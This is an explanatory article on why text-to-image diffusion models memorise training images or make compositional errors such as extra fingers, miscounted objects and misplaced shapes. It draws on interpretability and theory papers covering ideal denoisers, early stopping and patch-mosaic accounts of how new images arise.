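# Why text-to-image diffusion models sometimes fail to generalise, and what interpretability studies say about the causes

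## What does it mean for a text-to-image model to generalise?

A text-to-image model turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Most of the leading systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps until an image is left. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, is the best-known open example. These models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, and they usually produce scenes that none of those pictures contain. Sometimes, though, they reproduce a training photograph, draw a hand with six fingers, or draw four apples when the prompt specifies three. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its output, have traced some of these failures to particular parts of the models.

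### From prompt to picture

If a user types "a woman waving, with three red apples to the left of a blue teapot", the system splits the prompt into words and word pieces (tokens) and passes them to a text encoder, a separate network that turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Stable Diffusion 1.5 used CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Later models used the language model T5, and the newest often use general-purpose language models or ones that handle both text and images, as Zeng, Luo and colleagues note in *i1* (2026), a large experimental study of how to build text-to-image models. An encoder like T5 processes the whole sentence at once, so the embedding for "apples" also carries information about "red", "three" and perhaps the teapot.

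Some current systems rewrite the user's request before this stage. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model of nine billion parameters that turns the request into a longer and more detailed prompt. The image network may therefore receive a prompt that differs a good deal from what the user typed.

The picture begins as a grid of random numbers, usually in a compressed format rather than as pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained one network to compress images into a much smaller grid, called the latent, and to expand the latent back into an image. They then ran the whole diffusion process on the latent. Stable Diffusion's compressor turns a 256 by 256 pixel colour image, which is 196,608 numbers, into a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position, or 4,096 numbers.

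The denoiser, a trained network, then receives the noisy grid, the current noise level and the prompt's embeddings, and estimates the noise in the grid. A sampling procedure removes part of the estimated noise and runs the denoiser again on the result. Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40 steps, and the Qwen team trained a faster version that takes four. Coarse structure forms first and fine detail later. In *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) treat this order as characteristic of the whole method.

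The prompt acts on the grid through cross-attention. The network computes a query vector q from each position in the grid, and a key vector k and a value vector v from each token's embedding. A position then receives a weighted average of the values, with weights

softmax(q · k / √d)

taken over all the tokens, where d is the length of the vectors. A position where an apple is forming might put most of its weight on "apples" and take in mainly that token's value. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, parallel units that do this with their own learned queries, keys and values.

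Run this way, the system tends to produce pictures that match the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is guidance, in the form that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At every step the sampler runs the denoiser once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = ε(x, ∅) + ω · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the noisy grid, ε is the denoiser's noise estimate and ω is the guidance weight. At ω = 0 the prompt has no effect, and ω = 1 gives the ordinary prompted estimate. When ω is above 1, the images follow the prompt more closely and typically vary less. Zeng and colleagues used ω = 12 in their controlled experiments.

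Guidance matters to generalisation because it changes the distribution of a model's samples. Ho and Salimans tested it on a toy example with three classes, each a round cloud of points. As guidance grew stronger, each class's samples moved away from the other classes and bunched into smaller regions. So a strongly guided system would not reproduce the distribution of its training pictures even if its denoiser were perfect. After the last denoising step, the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

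### Training, and two kinds of image network

Training runs the process in the other direction. The training program takes a captioned image x, picks a noise level t at random, and mixes the image with random noise ε:

x_t = α_t · x + σ_t · ε

α_t and σ_t set how much image and noise the mixture x_t contains. The denoiser receives x_t, t and the caption, and the training program adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between its estimate of the noise and the true noise ε. The program blanks out the caption in about one in ten training examples so that the denoiser also learns to make the estimate without a caption, which guidance uses.

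Dividing the noise estimate by −σ_t gives the score, the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more probable. Most current systems use a variant called flow matching, in which the network learns a velocity from noise towards data. Lai and colleagues show that the two formulations are mathematically equivalent.

This training objective has no term for fingers, apples or left and right. The network learns to get those things right only to the extent that doing so lowers its average error at removing noise. Developers now add later training stages that target them more directly. For example, the Qwen team trained reward models that score anatomical plausibility and penalise images that leave out something in the prompt.

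Most papers use one of two denoiser designs. The U-Net, which Rombach and colleagues used, consists mainly of convolutions. A convolution computes its output at each position from a small neighbourhood, using the same weights everywhere in the image. Distant regions still influence each other at the coarse levels, because the network shrinks the grid before expanding it again. Designers also add attention layers at these levels.

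Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, built a diffusion model without convolutions. Their diffusion transformer divides the latent into patches (a 32 by 32 grid yields 256 patches of 2 by 2), adds a position code to each patch, and lets every patch exchange information with every other. It outperformed all earlier diffusion models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the diffusion transformer has no explicit spatial bias and learns all spatial structure from data. An explanation of new images based on the locality of convolutions therefore fits a U-Net by construction, but needs separate evidence for a transformer.

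The designs also differ in how text enters the model. Some transformers keep separate cross-attention layers. Others put text tokens and image patches in one sequence where all of them attend to one another, using either shared weights (single-stream) or separate weights for text and image (dual-stream). When Zeng and colleagues changed only this part of the model, scores on a test of prompt-following were close, at 84.7 for cross-attention and 86.8 for dual-stream. On a test of rendering long text in images, dual-stream scored 0.439 and cross-attention 0.211. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a joint sequence. Much of the interpretability literature concerns models with separate cross-attention, which is one reason for caution in applying its findings to the systems of 2026.

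### Novelty, fidelity and the right combination

In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) say that a model generalises when its samples have both novelty and fidelity. Novelty means that the samples are not copies of training images. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, which means that samples are of good quality and true to the distribution the training data came from. A model that copies its training set does not generalise either, because its samples have high fidelity but are not new.

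The denoiser with the lowest possible training error regenerates its training images, so a diffusion model can generalise only if its training error stays above that minimum. In supervised learning, by contrast, a network can fit every training example and still do well on new ones.

"Fidelity" is also used more loosely. *Generative Models* (2026) describes an older form of guidance as improving visual fidelity while reducing diversity, and there the word means how convincing the individual pictures look. Fidelity in Marion and Wu's sense also requires the right spread of pictures, which strong guidance can damage even as it makes individual pictures more convincing.

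Novelty and fidelity are both awkward to measure. To measure novelty, Marion and Wu counted a sample as a copy if its similarity to any training image exceeded 0.6 on SSCD, a score designed for detecting copied images. Other studies use thresholds of 0.5 or 0.7. The standard measure of fidelity is FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Marion and Wu computed FID against both the training images and a set of held-out images, expecting the gap between the two to reveal copying. They found almost no gap, even as their models shifted from generating new images to reproducing training images. A model can therefore copy wholesale and still get a good FID, so a study that reports only FID has not tested for generalisation.

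A text-to-image model must also produce an image with the right things in the right combination, which novelty and fidelity don't measure. A model that answers the teapot prompt with an original and flawless photograph of a harbour achieves both but still fails. For common prompts, one could in principle compare the output with real pictures that match the caption. No such pictures exist for a combination that nobody has photographed, and Marion and Wu mention fidelity under unseen prompts as a direction for future work. In practice, researchers check the content of each image, either with a program that finds objects and colours or by asking a vision-language model whether the image fits the text.

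### The failures

In the teapot example, the waving woman might be a particular person from a training photograph, in the same pose and against the same background. This is memorisation, a failure of novelty. Marion and Wu deliberately produced it in small models. After training for long enough on 2,048 images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, a U-Net generated near-copies of its training images.

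The model may also generate a person with six fingers on one hand. Each finger, the skin and the light may look right, but the image lacks fidelity, even though it is new, because such hands are extremely rare in the photographs the model learned from.

The other failures are what researchers call compositional errors, in which the model draws each part well but combines the parts wrongly. If four apples appear, the count is wrong even though every apple is fine. A red teapot beside blue apples is a failure of attribute binding, because the colours are on the wrong objects.

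Placing objects in the wrong positions is the same kind of failure, and Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) give a clear example in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*. They trained small transformers to draw two coloured shapes in a stated arrangement. With T5 as the text encoder, a model placed the shapes correctly in about 81% of images. Adding "the" before the second shape in the prompt reduced this to about 50%, although the shapes had the correct colours as often as before.

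Finally, the teapot may be missing. The Qwen team lists such concept omission among the common results of prompts with several entities or spatial constraints. The team's system for handling failures sorts them by presumed cause: too little similar material in the training data, a prompt that does not bring out an ability the model has, or a shortcoming of the later reward-based training. These causes require different fixes, but the resulting images may look the same.

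### Looking inside the network

Attention maps are the easiest place to start. For a given head and token, a map shows how much weight each image position puts on that token, and the map for "apples" often has its highest weights where the apples are. Wang and colleagues condensed more than 10 million maps into averages for each head. In a model whose text encoder assigned each token a fixed random vector, they found a head that linked the first object's region of the image to relation words such as "above". This head was active from the first step, before any picture had formed.

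Such a map shows only a correlation between a head putting weight on a word and the model drawing a correct image. The correct image may not depend on that head, because later layers might not use the information it passes on, or other heads might carry the same information. Testing this requires changing the head and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

Ablation does that by switching a component off. When Wang and colleagues removed the head's attention to relation words, the share of correct arrangements dropped from 67% to 33%. Doing the same to other heads had negligible effects, although a few of them had also shown attention from the second object to the relation words. Someone with only the maps would have put those heads on the list of causes. (The 33% that remained could reflect lucky placements or another route for the information. Ablation of a single head cannot tell these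 apart, and it can also miss a head that matters but has a backup.)

In the T5 model, masking the relation words barely changed the arrangements, but masking the word for the second shape cut relation accuracy by 50%. The encoder had already blended the relation into that word's embedding, so "above" itself was nearly redundant. Masking the marker at the end of the sentence ruined colour, shape and position together. This shows that the model needs the marker, but we learn little about what it uses the marker for, because an ablation is most informative when it damages one ability and spares the rest.

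Steering changes internal activations in a chosen direction instead of deleting them. In a prompt that placed another object to the lower left of a square, Wang and colleagues steered the embedding of "square" by subtracting a vector for "lower left" and adding a larger one for "lower right". The objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours. This is good evidence that the embedding encodes the arrangement and that the image network uses it. However, successful steering shows only that a direction can produce an effect, and the model may normally produce that effect another way.

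Generalisation can also be uneven. In *DreamReader*, a toolkit that collects these methods, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) used about 1,000 prompts to learn an intervention that adds spectacles to people in images from SDXL-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion. The intervention worked best in the early layers of the U-Net for one character and in the late layers for another, and it did not work on some prompts.

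All of this requires some idea of where to look, and a sparse autoencoder helps when there is none. This second network learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. People can often name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, but the name is again based only on a correlation until someone tests the feature by switching it off or turning it up. *D-Scope* (2026) applies the technique to diffusion transformers. It cites a study titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features", which gives reason to doubt that the features are the network's natural parts. Prakash and colleagues also caution that localised features may not capture the causal structure of a model's behaviour, and that editing them can have side effects.

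The most thorough intervention is to retrain the model with one thing changed. For a full-size system this takes a great deal of computing power (the 300 or so experiments in *i1* used more than 700,000 hours on specialised chips), and outsiders do not know what data most commercial models were trained on. Small models trained on artificial data avoid both problems. Wang and colleagues used three shapes, two colours and eight spatial relations, so they knew exactly what each model was trained on, could score every image automatically, and could swap the text encoder while keeping the rest fixed.

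It is uncertain whether a mechanism found in a small model also exists in a large one. Wang and colleagues tried their tools on PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model that generates ordinary scenes, and again found a small number of attention heads strongly linked to spatial arrangement. But PixArt-Sigma is poor at the spatial task, with more than trivial accuracy on only 8 of 30 pairs of objects.

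## Why do diffusion models not simply copy their training images?

A short calculation shows why the denoiser with the lowest training error regenerates its training images, and what kind of error a network must make to produce anything new.

### The denoiser with the lowest training loss

Suppose the training set consists of N images, y_1 to y_N, and the denoiser receives one of them with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

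x = y_i + σ · ε

(This leaves out the factor α_t, which changes the scale of the problem but not the argument.) Estimating the noise in x is equivalent to estimating the clean image. The denoiser can't tell for certain which image that was, since different images with different noise can give the same x. Some are more likely than others, though. The probability that x came from y_i is proportional to

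w_i = exp(−‖x − y_i‖² / 2σ²)

which shrinks quickly as the distance between x and y_i grows. Under a squared-error loss, the best single guess is the average of the possible answers, with each answer counting in proportion to its probability. The ideal denoiser is therefore

D(x, σ) = (w_1·y_1 + … + w_N·y_N) / (w_1 + … + w_N)

This is an average of the training images in which the ones closest to x count most.

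Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, describe how the average changes with the noise level. At very high noise, all the weights are nearly equal, so the output is the mean of the whole training set, whatever x is. At intermediate noise, only the images near x have much weight. At very low noise, the nearest image has almost all the weight, so the output is that image. A sampler goes through these levels in the same order, starting from random noise and moving towards a blurry average, then towards a small group of similar training images, and finally to one of them.

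Adding more images is not a practical way to stop the ideal denoiser from copying its training set. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that the copying continues unless the number of images grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and even a 32 by 32 greyscale image has 1,024 dimensions.

*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that the copying denoiser's training loss is always at least as low as that of the denoiser for the true distribution, the one we would like the network to learn. For data that fall into well-separated clusters, the gap between the two losses at low noise is at least proportional to d/σ², where d is the number of dimensions. A good optimiser therefore tends to move a large enough network away from the true distribution and towards copying the training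 images.

### An example with two training points

The smallest interesting training set has two "images" of one pixel each, with values −1 and +1. After cancelling a common factor, the weights are e^(x/σ²) for the point +1 and e^(−x/σ²) for the point −1, and the weighted average simplifies to

D(x, σ) = tanh(x/σ²)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. For a noisy input of x = 0.5, the two weights at σ = 2 are 56% and 44%, and the output is 0.12, close to the midpoint. The output rises to 0.96 at σ = 0.5 and to 1.00, to two decimal places, at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.2 the curve is almost vertical near zero, and the output climbs from −0.96 to +0.96 as x moves from −0.08 to +0.08. Every sampling run ends at −1 or +1.

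Kaiser and Kollmann imitate an imperfect network by treating the position of each training point as uncertain, with a standard deviation of δ. The best denoiser for these blurred points is

D_δ(x, σ) = [δ²·x + σ²·D(x, σ̃)] / σ̃², where σ̃² = σ² + δ²

The error makes the denoiser behave as if there were more noise than there is, so its output changes less abruptly as the input changes. It also makes the denoiser pass part of its input through unchanged. With δ = 0.5, x = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, the output is a weighted average of the input (86%) and the smoothed ideal output of 0.94 (14%). This gives about 0.56, a value that is not in the training set.

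| Noise level σ | Ideal denoiser at x = 0.5 | With model error δ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

As σ approaches zero, this denoiser returns its input unchanged and no longer pulls it towards a training point. The samples scatter around −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

Whether 0.56 is a good result depends on where the two points came from. If they are two readings of a quantity that varies continuously, 0.56 may be a plausible third. If the quantity can only be −1 or +1, it is a mistake. The same blur applied to photographs would only add grain to the training images. Errors can easily make an image new, but a network generalises only if it makes the particular kind of errors that produce new images that also look real.

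Marion and Wu group the explanations into three types. The network may be too small to copy its training images, training may stop before copying begins, or the network's design may make realistic errors more likely than other kinds.

### Networks too small to copy

The formula for the ideal denoiser has one term for each training image, so a network that computes it must store every image in some form. *Provable Separations* shows more precisely that a network representing this copying solution has to grow with the number of images, whereas a much more compact network can represent the score of a smooth true distribution. A given network should therefore be unable to copy once the dataset exceeds a certain size.

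Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, measured this threshold by training U-Nets of four sizes, from 6.7 million to 83 million parameters, on sets of 10 to 100,000 ImageNet images. They counted a sample as a copy if the nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. (Several of the studies use this test, which misses copies of images that occur twice in the training set, because the nearest and second nearest are then equally far away.) With small training sets, nearly every sample was a copy. The share fell to one half at about a quarter of a critical dataset size, and to zero just above the critical size, which was larger for larger networks. Using only the results from the three smaller networks, they predicted how the largest would behave when trained on 250,000 images. It made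 no copies, as predicted, and its FID was within 15% of the forecast.

Just above the critical size, however, the samples were new but blurred, and FID got worse before it improved again with more data, so a network that can no longer copy its training images may still be unable to generalise.

Limited capacity also can't be the whole explanation, because networks with plenty of parameters generalise too. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained a U-Net of about half a billion parameters on up to 16,384 pictures from CIFAR-10. That is about ten parameters for each of the 50 million or so numbers in the pictures, yet the network still produced good new images for a long stretch of training. Marion and Wu trained networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters, and the larger ones started copying sooner but made better images before that point. If generalisation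 came only from a shortage of parameters, adding more should have made it worse.

### Copying takes longer to learn

In the same month, Bonnaire et al. and Favero et al. independently found that a network that can copy its training images starts doing so only after long training.

Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets of 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and tested samples throughout training. FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of faces. Copies appeared after roughly 300 steps per training image, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and three million for 10,000, so the period in which the model makes good new faces gets longer as the dataset grows. By the same figures, a model with fewer than about 330 images would start copying before its samples were any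 good. With 32,768 faces, the error on unseen images was still close to the training error after 11 million steps.

On CIFAR-10, Favero and colleagues found the same proportionality with a much larger network. After 262,144 steps, all the samples from the models with smaller training sets were copies, compared with 1% from the model trained on 16,384 images. When they stopped training this model just before copying began, it made no copies and had an FID of 5.4. A line through the runs with at most 2,048 images predicted the onset of copying for 16,384 images with an error of 12%.

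The same rule held for a diffusion model that generates text, and for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which Favero and colleagues trained further on small sets of captioned pictures. After 8,192 steps of training on 8,192 pictures, Stable Diffusion's images were no closer to the training pictures than those pictures were to one another. By step 262,144, their similarity to the nearest training picture had doubled, and some scored above 0.5 on SSCD. This experiment comes closest to testing the rule on a full text-to-image system. But Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a far larger collection, so the experiment shows when it starts to copy a small new set, but reveals much less about its original training.

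Favero and colleagues explain why copying takes so long by splitting the ideal denoiser's score into two parts. The first is the score of the true distribution, which doesn't depend on which images are in the training set. The second is a set of small corrections, one around each training image, pointing towards that image. A model has to learn these corrections to copy its training images. In the example with two points, they are why the cliff is so steep at low noise.

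They then worked out how fast each part can be learned in kernel regression, a simplified form of learning that also describes very wide networks under certain conditions. The target breaks up into components, each with its own eigenvalue λ, and after a training time τ the remaining error in a component is e^(−λτ) times what it was at the start. Components with a large λ take little time and those with a small λ take a lot. For the true score, the eigenvalues don't depend on the number of training images N. The correction around one image, on the other hand, affects only the noisy versions of that image, which make up 1/N of the training examples. Its typical eigenvalue is therefore

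λ ≈ C · σ^ν / N

where C is a constant and ν, which is 1 or 2 in common cases, depends on the kernel. Learning time goes as 1/λ, so the time needed to copy is at least proportional to N/σ^ν. It grows in step with the dataset, and it is longest at the low noise levels where the copying solution is sharpest.

Bonnaire and colleagues reached the same result for a two-layer network with a random, frozen first layer. In this network, the eigenvalues form two separate groups, one responsible for generalising and one for memorising. When the network is large, only the memorising group depends on N. Both derivations concern systems far simpler than a U-Net, but they are worth taking seriously because real U-Nets show the proportionality they predict.

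An image that occurs a hundred times in the training set has a hundred times the weight, so by the same reasoning a network should learn to copy it about a hundred times sooner. A large model could therefore reproduce a few of its training images, as Stable Diffusion does, while still being very far from copying the whole training set.

Studies disagree somewhat about whether a model copies an image once it has processed it often enough. Bonnaire and colleagues trained models on sets of different sizes and used the entire set at every step, so that after a given number of steps every model had processed each of its images equally often. Models with larger sets still began copying later. Favero and colleagues report that copying began after about the same number of steps with small batches as with the full dataset, and conclude that its onset depends on the number of steps. But when Marion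 and Wu raised the batch size from 16 to 128 on CIFAR-10, copying began after proportionally fewer steps, and so after about the same number of passes through the data. A possible explanation, which seems not to have been tested, is that gradients from very small batches are so noisy that a larger batch makes each step more effective, up to some batch size.

The effects of capacity and training time are also hard to separate in practice. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the dataset size at which copying disappears rose when they trained for three or eight times as long. So a threshold measured at the end of a single training run may partly reflect the run's length. Their account allows for both explanations. With few images a model copies almost at once, with very many it never can, and in the wide range between them the outcome depends on when training stops.

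### What the design of the network contributes

Early stopping explains why a model has not yet learned to copy its training images, but not why what it has learned by then is enough to generate a convincing face.

The classic evidence that diffusion models can stop copying when they have enough training images comes from Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They divided the CelebA face dataset into two sets with no image in common, trained one U-Net on each, and started both from the same random noise. With up to 100 images per set, each network reproduced its own training faces, so their outputs were unrelated. With 1,000, the samples still resembled particular training faces, with distortions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which was in neither training set.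 Because the networks were trained on different images, this common result must come from what the two sets have in common and from how such networks learn.

This is strong evidence that the networks' output does not depend on the particular images in the training set, but weaker evidence that they have learned the true distribution of images, since two networks of the same design may well make the same mistakes. Kadkhodaie and colleagues note that realistic-looking samples do not guarantee an accurate distribution.

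Favero and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 2,048 faces per set and tracked the results during training. The two networks generated nearly identical images until copying began, and then their outputs moved closer to their own training sets. Networks can therefore agree in this way without 100,000 images, if training stops before copying begins. However, many of the faces from this early phase were not globally coherent.

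The same team tested the drawbacks of early stopping on strings of symbols from artificial grammars with several levels of rules, where a program can check whether a string is valid. For one grammar with five levels, a model needs about 10,000 examples to learn every rule. A model trained on 1,024 learned the lower levels, which govern small groups of neighbouring symbols, but its strings satisfied the deepest rules only after it had begun to copy, because those strings were copies. On a simpler grammar that requires about 4,096 examples, a model trained on 16,384 learned to write new strings, fewer than 15% of which contained errors, well before it started copying. Stopping early prevents copying in both cases, but a model with too little data never goes through a period in which its output is both new and correct.

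Kadkhodaie and colleagues also proposed an explanation for what the networks learn. For a given noisy image x, they could write the output of their U-Net as

D(x) = Σ λ_k · ⟨x, e_k⟩ · e_k

The network splits x into patterns e_k, keeps those with λ_k near 1 and suppresses those with λ_k near 0. The patterns differ from image to image, but they are wave-like, with the waves running along contours and across smooth areas. Such patterns are close to optimal for images made of smooth regions with regular edges. Networks trained on artificial images for which other patterns would have been better still used some of the wave-like ones and denoised less well as a result, so at least part of this tendency comes from the network rather than from the photographs.

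The preference for wave-like patterns may be peculiar to U-Nets. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence of it in convolutional networks, but the diffusion transformer did not appear to share it. Diffusion transformers still generalise, and many current image generators use them, so generalisation cannot depend on wave-like patterns. Another possible explanation is the locality of convolutions, which allows far more detailed predictions about the images a convolutional network will generate.

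### Is the question settled?

Marion and Wu consider the question of why large diffusion models don't memorise "largely resolved". The number of training steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and nobody trains for long enough to reach it with the datasets that companies use. If the figure of 300 steps per image carried over to a billion images, copying would begin after 300 billion steps. That figure comes from a tiny network, and larger networks start copying sooner, so only the order of magnitude matters. Marion and Wu think researchers should now study what a model learns before copying begins.

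Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are good evidence for the second half of this claim. They changed one setting at a time and recorded when copying started and how close the samples came to the real distribution before that.

| Change | Start of copying | Best fidelity before copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More training images (2,048 to 16,384) | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Larger network (3 to 201 million parameters) | Sooner | Better |
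| Larger batch (16 to 128) | Sooner, in proportion | Worse |
| Higher learning rate (0.00001 to 0.0004) | Later than the larger steps would suggest | Better |

Batch size and learning rate both affect how good the network's images get, although neither changes what the network can represent. According to existing theory, large, noisy steps prevent training from settling into the narrow minimum that corresponds to copying. This only partly explains the effect, because the theory describes where training ends up, and the improvement in these experiments came earlier.

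Before running any experiments, Marion and Wu also drew the curves they expected, one of which was wrong. They had expected the distance between generated and real images to fall steadily until copying began and then rise. In a typical run, with 2,048 images and 92 million parameters, it fell, rose, and fell again. This double descent appeared whether the generated images were compared with the training images or with held-out ones, which rules out ordinary overfitting as the cause. For a while, the network had a low training loss but produced a distribution far from the right one. Marion and Wu tested whether it was learning different noise levels at different speeds but found no pattern, and the double descent remains unexplained. They noticed a similar bump in the FID curves that Bonnaire and colleagues had published without comment, but found none in their own experiments on ImageNet.

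Not everyone agrees that even the first half is settled. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, still call it a "fundamental mystery" when models change from memorising to generalising and why this takes so little data. The linear rule doesn't resolve this, because it gives the rate at which the onset moves but not how many images a model needs to learn faces or kitchens properly.

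The more serious difficulty comes from Kaiser and Kollmann, who looked for effects of memorisation that do not depend on any sample being a copy. They took well-trained image models, added noise to training images and to unseen validation images, and compared how accurately the models restored each:

G(σ) = (validation error − training error) / training error

If a model had learned only the true distribution, G would be about zero. In every model tested, G was clearly positive at intermediate noise levels, and it grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller datasets. Eventually the validation error began to rise while the training error kept falling.

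Their simplified model shows how this can happen without any copying. It places training and validation points alternately around a circle and applies the error-prone denoiser D_δ. At intermediate noise, the denoiser pulls a noisy training point back towards its original position, but pulls a noisy validation point towards its neighbours, which are training points. At very high noise it sends both to the overall average, and at very low noise it leaves both almost unchanged, so the difference disappears. A smaller δ makes the difference larger because it brings D_δ closer to the ideal denoiser, which copies the training data.

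Kaiser and Kollmann then examined images during generation, when there is no correct answer to compare them with. At each stage they took the model's current estimate of the finished picture and measured its similarity to the 20 nearest training images and the 20 nearest validation images of the same class. The estimates were closer to the training images, especially in larger models and after longer training. However, the estimates did not become less similar to the validation images, and the models were improving by the usual standards.

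Marion and Wu's claim holds up as an explanation of why a large model does not reproduce its training set wholesale. The linear rule has held in tests by three groups, on faces, small photographs and text, though all at modest scale. It is less convincing as an account of memorisation in general, because dependence on the training images builds up gradually, long before a test for copies would detect it. Whether that dependence does any harm is not known, and Kaiser and Kollmann leave open how it relates to copying in finished images or to leaks of private data.

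Most of this work leaves out text prompts. With a prompt, the ideal denoiser averages only over the training images that have that prompt as their caption. In the example with two points, if +1 has the caption "cat" and −1 the caption "dog", the ideal output for "cat" is +1 at every noise level, even when the input is pure noise. Most captions in a large dataset belong to only one or a few images, so the ideal denoiser usually has very few images to average over. Real networks reduce this effect by sharing what they learn between captions. Kaiser and Kollmann tested the effect by automatically sorting CIFAR-10 into more and more classes and retraining a model on each version. The gap between training and validation images widened as the classes became narrower, mostly at high noise, where the broad layout of a picture forms. They regard text prompts as the extreme case, although they did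 not test any. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) describes memorisation in models with conditions such as classes or prompts as still largely unexplored, and adds that results from models without them may not carry over.

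## How do they make new images, and why do extra fingers appear?

In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (translation equivariance). Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derived a formula for the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. The formula generates new images without any training, and these closely match the images trained networks produce, including some with too many limbs.

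### Building images from patches

In the ideal denoiser, all the pixels share one set of weights over the training images, so they move together towards the same image.

Suppose first that the denoiser is equivariant but can still use the whole image. It can't distinguish a training image from a shifted version of it, so the best such denoiser treats every shifted version as another training image. The model can still produce only training images and shifted copies of them.

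Locality makes a much larger difference. A denoiser that sees only a patch around each pixel has to weigh the training images by how well they match that patch. The pixels in one corner may match one training image best while the pixels in the opposite corner match another, so different parts of the picture move towards different training images. With locality alone, each part can still draw only on the same place in the training images. Adding equivariance removes that limit, and the formula becomes

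D_i(x) = Σ w_p · c_p / Σ w_p, where w_p = exp(−‖x_i − p‖² / 2σ²)

Here x_i is the noisy patch around pixel i, p runs over every patch at every position in every training image, and c_p is the colour at the centre of p. The formula is the same as the ideal denoiser's, except that it uses patches instead of whole images.

Kamb and Ganguli proved that, if the sampling process converges, each pixel in the finished image has exactly the colour at the centre of the training patch that best matches the pixel's surroundings. They call such an image a patch mosaic.

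Their smallest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. There are only two patches to match, so every pixel must have the majority colour of the nine pixels in its patch. A single white pixel on black breaks this rule, because eight of the nine are black. A white square breaks it at the corners, where only four of the nine are white. But a 4 by 4 white square without its four corner pixels satisfies the rule everywhere. This blob can sit anywhere in the picture, and a picture with several of them, a few pixels apart, also satisfies the rule. The ideal denoiser can produce only the two training images, while the number of images the patch version can produce grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

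In trained networks, the patch shrinks during sampling. Kamb and Ganguli measured which input pixels affected the output at the centre, and found a wide area at high noise but little more than a 3 by 3 square at the end. They had no theory to predict these sizes, so at each noise level they chose the patch size whose output best matched the network's. The shrinking helps to prevent copying. Low noise makes the weights more selective, but a small patch has many close matches in the training set, so Kamb and Ganguli argue that no single training image dominates the output.

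Convolutional networks usually fill the space beyond an image's edges with zeros, which lets them detect which pixels are near an edge. The formula therefore matches edge patches only with edge patches, and corners with corners. When Kamb and Ganguli trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with edges that wrapped around instead of being padded with zeros, both the network and the formula produced images that looked more like texture than digits.

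### How well the formula predicts real networks

For each set of images, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same 100 samples of random noise to a trained network and to the formula, and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. They used two network designs without attention, a U-Net and a ResNet (here a plain stack of eight convolutional layers). The table gives the median r², which is 1 for a perfect match.

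| Training images | ResNet, patch formula | ResNet, ideal denoiser | U-Net, patch formula | U-Net, ideal denoiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

This is unusually strong evidence for a theory of a neural network, because the theory predicts individual pictures and not just averages. The one exception is the U-Net trained on faces. The version of the formula without equivariance, in which a patch can match only patches from the same place, did better there than the full formula (0.90 against 0.85). Eyes and mouths are always in about the same place in these photographs, and the U-Net's field of view covers the whole picture, so it can use absolute position. The ResNet's field of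 view is at most 17 by 17 pixels in a 32 by 32 picture, and its faces are less orderly.

These networks are tiny, though, and lack most of what a modern image generator contains. When Kamb and Ganguli compared the formula with a published U-Net with attention layers, trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² fell to 0.77. The patch formula still matched the network's pictures better than the ideal denoiser, which scored 0.48. In the largest group of pictures, the network produced a recognisable object, while the formula produced only a mosaic with roughly the same colours and outlines. Attention seems to create much of the coherence that the patch theory doesn't explain, but Kamb and Ganguli have no quantitative account of how.

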